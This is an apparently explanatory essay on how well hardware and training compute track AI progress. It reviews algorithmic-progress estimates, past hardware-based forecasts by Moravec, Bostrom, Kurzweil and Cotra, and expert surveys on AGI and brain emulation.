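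The Epoch AI review estimates that methods improve around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy". Even the low end matters when hardware is used as a measure of progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and hardware and spending account for about 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve sixfold, that share falls to 47%.

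### Methods that need more computing power

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for every developer, large or small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model and removed its improvements one at a time, such as newer ways of adjusting the parameters or of representing word order. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from an older design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The researchers could explain less than 100× of the supposed 22,000× saving, even after adding rough figures from other studies for improvements they could not test.

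Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that save more compute as models grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

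They then extended these trends to the amount of compute that developers typically used in 2023.

| Improvement | Estimated saving at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance of size and data, as in Chinchilla | 3.7× |
| All other improvements in the estimate | 2.6× |
| **Total** | **About 3,360×** |

The switch to Transformers and the better balance account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have gained about 20× from the same improvements, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have provided.

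This makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and method. The extra compute of the past decade would have produced much smaller gains without the Transformer, which would itself have been only a modest improvement without that compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them.

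The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. When increasingly large modern models are compared with LSTMs, methods appear to improve by about 63% a year, even if developers invented nothing new in that time, because the modern models' advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant 2× advantage and show no annual progress.

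The weak point of the MIT study is its scale, since none of its models had more than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes in its review that the conclusions extend the measured trends by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in a trend's slope produces a large error in the result, although the two main improvements still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had considered improvements of this kind and judged their effect negligible. But their data came from published models rather than controlled experiments, so they could not easily distinguish a better slope from growth in compute.

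Better data are another part of what the estimates call "algorithmic" progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that combined public model designs and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the newest text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, while the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The text improved because people learned to collect more of it and filter it better.

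The combined improvements in this experiment came to only 1.57× a year, about half the usual estimate. The models were small, so the experiment may have missed gains that appear only at larger scales, and the test covered ten fairly easy sets of questions. Careful filtering of training text may matter less for large models, which can also learn from lower-quality text. Some innovations save no compute but still make hardware more useful by preventing very large training runs from failing.

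### Frontier models

Training compute remains a reasonable guide to ability across many models. Ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of their scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the systems in the index simulates biological neurons, so their progress doesn't support using neuron counts as a measure.

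The relationship is looser among the best models of a given period, as the original scores for several leading models show.

| Model | Released | Ability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | Not published |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | Not published, but probably more than GPT-5's |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.51 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | About a fifth of Grok 4's |

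GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so with equal methods it should have scored about 0.27 points lower (0.168 × ln 5). Instead it scored 0.14 points higher. The 0.41-point difference between its expected and actual scores equals about nine months of progress at the usual rate, although this estimate is also subject to the uncertainty in k.

GPT-4.5 is the more striking case because it came from the same company as GPT-5. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a very large initial training run, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found the result disappointing. GPT-5 probably used less training compute and scored 0.56 points higher, about a year's progress. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, OpenAI gained 0.88 points, more than a year and a half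 of normal progress, without a larger initial run.

Those gains still took compute. SemiAnalysis attributes them to training after the initial run, especially reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using the size of the initial run as a measure of progress than against using compute in general. Researchers know little about how efficiently developers use compute in this later stage, because companies publish few figures for it.

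The arrival of models trained this way roughly coincided with faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ability of leading models rose by 0.35 points per year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none, so the change of pace is not certain. But growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, also appears to have sped up in the same year. According to the Epoch AI review, abilities recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale.

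### Computing power spent on answers

GPT-5 and the other recent models in this comparison also use more compute when they answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and tries alternatives before it replies. Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP for a 500-token reply, and about 10<sup>16</sup> if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, although its training compute is the same in both cases.

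On many mathematics and science questions, accuracy rises by a similar amount each time the amount of reasoning increases by the same factor, much as chess ratings rose with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. Part of the computing then takes place each time someone uses the model, so a single model can perform at several levels, depending on how much computing its user is willing to pay for.

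The software around a model also affects its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available during a long task.

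Both results come from the same trained model, so training compute cannot explain the difference of 37 percentage points. The foundation considers the lower score fairer for comparison with other companies' models, since all of them can use the standard software. The higher score better reflects what the model can do with tools designed for it. Both are valid, but someone plotting ability against training compute has to choose one, and that choice changes the plotted score by more than the gain from many new models.

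Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 167 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 about a year earlier. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from additional training compute, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a compute figure for Astra. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published one for its leading closed models of 2026. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, from 2025.

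Researchers outside these companies can therefore test the newest models' capabilities but cannot check whether training compute would have predicted them. They can estimate compute from a company's chips and the likely length of a training run, but these estimates are hard to verify and may miss compute spent on reinforcement learning or on generating training data. The companies know their own figures and can still use scaling laws to plan the next model. For everyone else, training compute has lost much of its appeal as a proxy, which was that it was easy to measure.

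## How forecasts based on hardware have turned out

Hardware-based forecasts of machine intelligence usually give one date by which computers will have as much computing power as a brain and another by which machines will match human ability. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) linked the two, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". If he was right, a forecaster who gets the first date right should come close on the second.

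### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Several of the dates forecast for hardware have passed, so those forecasts can be checked. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom assumed that the brain performs between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, with Moravec's figure as the lower end. Kurzweil used 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> in his forecast for 2019, which comes from his 1999 book and is quoted in *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019).

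| Forecast | Hardware, in operations per second | Result | Intelligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> for $10 million before 2010 | Met by 2004 | Machines better than people in every important way within about 50 years | Not yet due |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10<sup>14</sup> in the fastest supercomputer by 2004–2008, and 10<sup>17</sup> by 2015–2024 | Both met | Enough knowledge of the brain to imitate its methods by about 2012 | Missed |
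| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | 10<sup>14</sup> in home computers before 2030 | On course | Household robots with a lizard's abilities by 2010, and human-level robots by 2040 | First missed, second not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) by 2019 | Missed by a factor of hundreds | Human-level intelligence by 2029 | Not yet due |

Moravec's 1988 supercomputer forecast came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, but 2010 seems to have been his date for a supercomputer that fast.

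Moravec's later forecast for home computers also looks sound. Grace (2015) found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's graph, and judged the two fairly consistent. The chip that Carlsmith cited in 2020 performed 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for about $10,000. For the same performance to cost $1,000 by 2030, price-performance has to improve by 26% a year, and it has recently been improving faster.

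Moravec's forecasts about robots did worse. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 human-sized robots would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. He thought they would need about 5 billion instructions per second, five times the speed of a high-end desktop computer in 1999. At the yearly doubling he reported for the 1990s, computers would reach that speed in less than three years. By 2010 shops sold small robot vacuum cleaners, which he had also foreseen, but nobody sold a robot that could do all of those chores.

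Moravec had said that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human skills after they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Household chores were such a case in 2010, at least for robots with enough power to match a lizard's brain. He could have answered that hardly anyone was working on the problem, since he counted only a few dozen small research groups. But that would mean progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on computing power.

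Bostrom began with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Reaching 10<sup>14</sup> would take about six doublings, or six years if speed doubled every 12 months and nine if it doubled every 18. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that level in 2005, within this range. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list had passed 10<sup>17</sup> by June 2019, also within his range of dates for that level.

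Bostrom had much less evidence for his software forecast. He expected researchers to imitate the brain's learning methods, and he called his estimate that they would know enough to do this in fifteen years "a wild guess". Neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain learns. Bostrom also doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, would work well beyond a few thousand neurons. AI has since advanced largely through backpropagation, which developers now use to train language models with many billions of parameters. They did this without the knowledge of the brain that he thought they would need.

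Bostrom's paper outlined a case that superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly every field, would exist by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant only to present the case for that date, and that he gave it a probability below 50%. By 2008 the hardware had arrived on schedule, but he saw no major breakthrough in general AI.

Kurzweil is the only one of the three whose hardware forecast clearly failed. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* puts his $4,000 at about $6,000 in 2019 dollars and compares his forecast with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and performed 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. An AI chip is a fairer comparison. At the price per FLOP/s of the chip Carlsmith cited, $6,000 would have bought about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, still more than 300 times too little. At the recent 49% annual improvement, closing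 that gap would take almost 15 years.

His forecast failed partly because he set a higher target than Moravec did. The same $6,000 would have bought more than half of Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup>. Both men expected cheap brain-equivalent computers at about the same time, but Moravec's forecast was nearly right and the other was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

Kurzweil also expected people to be able to scan an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. If he meant a scan detailed enough to copy the brain's wiring, this forecast failed too, since nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain that way.

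Kurzweil's 1999 and 2005 books both gave 2029 as the date for human-level machine intelligence, according to the opening pages of *The Singularity is Nearer*. He could still be right. If he is, the price of a brain's worth of computing will have been a poor guide, because developers will have reached human level by spending far more than $4,000, well before an ordinary buyer could afford that much computing.

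### The missing step from hardware to intelligence

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known claims about AI, including Kurzweil's forecasts. They found that experts' judgement about when AI would arrive was generally unreliable, and they had more confidence in explicit models. Forecasters who extend a hardware growth curve to the brain's computing power need a reason to expect intelligence at that point, but they often don't give one. Their forecasts may still look like explicit models because anyone can check the curve.

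All three forecasters also tried to explain how hardware would lead to intelligence. Moravec assumed that researchers would find the software as their machines improved, Bostrom expected neuroscience to provide it, and Kurzweil relied partly on brain scanning. These predictions have failed most clearly, while the forecasts about hardware itself did fairly well overall.

Moravec's best evidence for his assumption was historical. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but Moravec estimated that the power available to an individual AI program stayed near one million instructions per second. As funding fell and the number of research groups grew, researchers moved from machines that cost millions of dollars to desktop workstations. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars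 across the country.

This explains why AI could stall for thirty years while computers improved. It also shows that forecasters should count the computing power that researchers use, because the most powerful machines may be used for something else. But Moravec already knew how AI had fared when he proposed the explanation, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. He also had to explain his own earlier forecasts. In 1974 he put the brain at 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in about ten years. By 1998 his estimate was a hundred times higher.

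### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a forecast with a more definite link between hardware and intelligence. She estimated the compute needed to train a human-level system, whereas Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run one. Because training produces the software, her estimate also covered part of the software problem. Her forecast was for "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but most readers have treated it as a forecast of human-level AI.

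The writer Scott Alexander describes the method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of the forecast. Cotra first asked how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she based her guesses on several quantities from biology, called biological anchors.

The lowest anchor was the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest was all the computing done by every animal's nervous system over the course of evolution, more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. Nearly all of it occurred in nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, because there have been so many of them. Between these, Cotra considered artificial networks that use about as much computing as a brain, and a network whose number of parameters matched the information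 in the human genome.

For the brain-sized networks, she also had to consider how long a task lasts before the network can learn whether it did well. In simplified form, the training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times n$$

where F is the computing the network does per second of experience, H is the length of a task in seconds, and n is the number of tasks it must practise. Suppose F is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and n is 10<sup>13</sup>. Training takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP if each task lasts a second, about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> if it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> if it lasts a year. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns to run a company might have to wait years.

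Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a range of possible compute requirements. She then forecast how much developers would spend, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how far better methods would reduce the compute needed. From these she estimated when a developer could afford the required training run, and used that year as her forecast for human-level AI. The median was in the early 2050s.

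She wrote in the report that she had spent the least time on estimating how much methods would improve. Her main evidence was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who took six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, which is equivalent to methods improving by about 70% a year.

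Cotra chose a slower rate, about 30% a year. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test because they can aim at it directly, but nobody could yet measure the compute needed for a transformative model. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that some readers would want to adjust the rate upward instead.

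### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the resources a brain uses reveal little about what a different design would need, because the two would use them differently. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will reach human level when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky thought a figure in FLOP was no better a basis for predicting a date.

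Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900 because they had learned how. It would be strange to express that knowledge as an annual saving in materials. Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to reach human-level AI, researchers would probably find a better method before then. He therefore expected human-level AI sooner than Cotra did, whether or not deep learning succeeded.

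Defenders of the model can answer that it didn't depend on any single anchor. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network trained on tasks that last hours to days. He also argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky described had not happened by February 2026. Developers improved AI mainly by adding compute, and the effect of better methods could be measured as a multiple of that compute.

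AI models that use more computing when answering may be an exception. Some critics see them as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they raised ability without a matching increase in the computing used for the initial training run. Alexander accepts that progress on longer tasks sped up around 2024, but thinks the change was too small to overturn the forecasting model.

Since 2021, AI ability has continued to rise fairly smoothly with effective compute, which favours Cotra's defenders on one point. But Yudkowsky's main objection was about how much compute human-level AI would need, and a smooth rise is compatible with either 10<sup>28</sup> or 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

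### What the retrospectives found

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, then extended the model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an earlier review by Alexander, describes Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

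In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI, and Alexander used the results to explain what Cotra's 2020 forecast had got wrong. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of computing. They had not allowed for longer training runs, which added a little to the growth of compute. Their largest error was to assume that methods improved by 30% a year, when Epoch AI estimated about 200%. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had assumed.

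On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about three-quarters of that error. Alexander thinks Cotra went wrong because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and methods improve faster on harder ones. The image-recognition results described earlier show the same pattern.

GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the distance to human-level AI in Cotra's model at about twelve powers of ten. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, covering that distance takes

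$$t = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}$$

| Annual growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years needed | Year reached, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | Cotra and Davidson, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | Epoch AI's data, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 12× | Epoch AI's data, according to Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |

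These dates are only approximate, because the full models don't assume constant growth. If compute grew 3.6-fold a year, a developer would reach the required amount about a decade before Cotra's median date. Her date is later partly because a forecaster has to let growth in spending slow as it approaches what companies or countries can afford.

The table nevertheless shows how much one input can matter. If Cotra had kept the 70% rate from the AlexNet study, covering the distance would have taken about 18 years instead of 21.6. If she had used 200% and changed nothing else, it would have taken 13. Before the results were known, a critic who writes as Nostalgebraist warned that the elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, such as the rate at which methods improve. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single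 values for such rates. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

The corrected growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's later range for improvement in methods runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the low end would cover the twelve powers of ten by 2034, and the high end would have covered them in 2025. People can check spending and chip prices against company accounts and price lists, but the rate at which methods improve, which caused most of the error, is still an estimate.

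Alexander writes that Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's report, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, shows that faster growth only partly explains that date.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date when AI could do all economic tasks |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
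| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox averaged this last result with faster and slower scenarios to get about 2030. Without the lower requirement, faster growth would have moved the date by only about five years.

Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with the methods of 2022. Crox reduced this by a factor of 5,000, to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. He estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 had used about 10<sup>27</sup> effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective FLOP, which Davidson based partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

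Both steps are open to doubt. Crox says the 2.5% figure is hard to support with data, and the animal evidence links brain size to ability only loosely. In his conservative scenario, the 2024 systems could do 1% of the tasks and the remaining gap was a hundred times as large. This raised the requirement to 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP and, with slower growth, moved the date to about 2036. In his aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026.

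### The compute requirement is still a guess

Critics replied to Alexander that better growth figures can't fix the method, because the compute needed for human-level AI was a guess from the start. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing and their errors are independent. For example, three people estimating the length of a room will probably get closer by averaging their estimates than by relying on one. But the computing done by nematodes over evolution may have no connection with what a developer needs to train a model. If so, averaging an estimate of it with other guesses doesn't bring the answer closer to the truth, and the fact that one extreme guess happens to balance another is little reason to trust the result.

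The choice between anchors matters when they differ greatly in the compute they require. Tasks that last a year need about 30 million times as much training compute as tasks that last a second, which adds 7 years to a forecast if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 13 years at the rate Cotra assumed. Alexander argues that the choice matters less than it seems, because effective compute can grow by several powers of ten in a few years. This is true when the anchors differ little, since each extra power of ten adds about a year at 10.7-fold growth.

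Growth in training compute may also slow before developers have enough for human-level AI. Crox thinks it can keep up its recent pace only until about 2030, when a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. If human-level AI needs much more compute than developers can reach by then, each further tenfold increase could take several years. An estimate of the required compute that was a thousand times too low would then make the forecast date much too early.

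Alexander calls Cotra's median wrong because most current forecasts are earlier and the 2050s no longer seem plausible. That compares one set of forecasts with another. He also notes that the corrected model's date of 2030 matches current expectations, but those could also be wrong. When he wrote his review, he believed human-level AI had not yet been invented, so no one could yet check Cotra's date or Yudkowsky's expectation that it would come sooner.

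The record counts against the lowest estimates of the computing required. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the one-lifetime anchor of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, before adjusting for better methods. If a lifetime's worth of computing had been enough with the methods of 2020, developers should have had human-level AI well before 2025. By early 2026, models could complete most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours, so Alexander rules out the anchor based on one-second tasks.

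The hardware forecasts of the 1990s can be tested in a similar way. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but human-level machines did not follow within the next twenty years. Either his estimate was too low, or having enough hardware does not quickly lead to the necessary software. Forecasts with later dates can't be tested this way until developers have trained models with the required compute.

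Cotra has since made forecasts that she can check sooner. She now works at METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for what AI would be able to do that year. About a month later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her predictions for software engineering already felt much too conservative. As in 2020, she had expected slower progress, but this time she was forecasting what models could do, which didn't require guessing how much compute human-level AI would need.

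## What surveyed experts say about hardware and brain simulation

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra each relied on personal judgement to link computing power to machine intelligence. Surveys collect such judgements from many people, though most cover only when human-level AI will arrive. A few researchers have also asked experts how it will come about, or when someone will emulate a brain.

### Which approaches would contribute most

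For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked for the "research approaches that might contribute the most to the development of such HLMI". Respondents could tick any number of 17 options, some of which appear below.

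| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods currently completely unknown | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

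The average respondent ticked nearly five options, so a tick was a fairly weak endorsement. Müller and Bostrom described the list as an eclectic mix, meant partly to make people think about what HLMI involves before they guessed a date for it. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

The groups disagreed sharply about emulation.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Ticked whole brain emulation | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
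|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 | 65% | 46% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | – | 2048 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | – | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 0% | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 29% | 2040 |

About two-thirds of the respondents who chose emulation came from the AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. Among the other respondents, roughly one in six chose it. Müller and Bostrom found no statistically significant differences between the groups on any other option, including hardware, but with groups this small, even a considerable difference could fail to reach significance.

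People who thought the subject misguided may also have been less likely to reply. Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether those who didn't reply held different views from those who did.

Since the survey, developers have made the most progress by training artificial neural networks on large datasets with fast hardware. Each of those three options got between 35% and 40% in the survey, behind cognitive science. Nobody has emulated a brain, so the most cited authors' lack of interest in emulation looks sound so far.

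An earlier poll dealt more directly with brain simulation. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who answered, 16 thought people already understood enough or would within ten years, while 45 thought it would take at least a hundred years or never happen. Ten years later, people still didn't understand enough. The organisers didn't ask whether a team could copy a brain without understanding it, though that hope is the main argument for emulation.

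### What researchers thought had driven progress

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted in autumn 2023. AI Impacts asked some of them what would have happened to AI progress over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The five inputs were cheaper computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, researchers' effort, and progress in algorithms.

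Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. Data and funding ranked in between. But their estimates were fairly even, and they thought every input had contributed substantially. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

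The ranking is less informative than it looks, because "half" meant different things for different inputs. For computing, respondents had to imagine that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale, so if the real price fell to a hundredth, the imagined price would have fallen only to a tenth. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, ten years of this slower progress would leave a dollar buying about a seventh as much computing as it otherwise would. That is a larger reduction than halving the funding, which may be part of why respondents ranked computing first.

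Computing and funding also overlap. Developers spent much of their extra money on chips, so a respondent who credited very large training runs would have had to divide the credit between the two inputs. Half as much progress in algorithms is also hard to define. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, half of a decade's progress on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 240, which is difficult to reconcile with a place near the bottom of the ranking. Grace and colleagues suspected that some people had misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress.

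AI Impacts has kept its survey questions nearly the same over the years, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It published another edition in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024, so the 2023 ranking may not be the latest. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that edition, covers the new dates and the answers about risk but does not mention the question about inputs.

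*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey with a more extreme question, about the effect of unlimited computing resources. In that survey, 51.2% of participants expected the rate of AI progress to at least double. The others expected a smaller gain or none, so they must have thought something other than computing was limiting research.

The same participants also made a forecast about hardware. Their median estimate was a more than 75% chance that the growth in computing OpenAI had reported in 2018, a doubling roughly every three months, would continue for ten years. Since 2020, training compute has grown fivefold a year, which is a doubling about every five months. That is still very fast, but over a few years it produces far less computing than the trend most of these experts expected to last.

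### Whether scaling up current approaches would be enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. According to van der Weij, about 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. In the survey, 76% said scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

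TechSpot reported this as a judgement about adding computing power and data to current models. The question was broader and covered every current approach, not just language models. Someone might answer "unlikely" because today's methods lack an essential ability that more computing power would not provide. According to The Decoder, the panel's researchers identified several such gaps, including long-term planning and continual learning.

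The result is evidence against the claim that more hardware is sufficient, though only as the judgement of mostly academic researchers. Computing power could still track progress, since a researcher could believe both that cheaper computing did more than anything else for AI in the past decade and that AGI still needs a new idea.

It is also unclear which later methods count as a "current approach". Developers have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering. Some respondents might regard these as scaling, and others as the sort of new idea they had in mind.

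In a more recent survey, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Of these researchers, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample and question differ from AAAI's, so the lower figure doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds.

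The answers were not entirely consistent either. About 23 of the 103 said that AGI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are sufficient to build it. So at least three people believed that AGI exists without being sure that current methods could produce it. They may have defined AGI differently for the two questions, or had different ideas of what counts as a method.

### When neuroscientists expect brain emulations

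Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists about brain emulation. They received 312 responses between August and October 2024: 33 from experts on how brains store memories (a 12.1% response rate) and 279 from people listed in the booklets of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3%). About 230 people finished the whole survey.

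The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts were less likely to reply in large numbers. It also offered $20 or $75.

The survey counted a model as a whole brain emulation only if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original brain's. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that "there will have existed a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of each species. The median answers were:

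| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worm *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These ranges show how unsure a typical participant was, not how much participants disagreed. For a human brain, the typical participant's range covered 125 years. The only dates the form offered after 2095 were 2125, 2150 and 2200, so an answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137.

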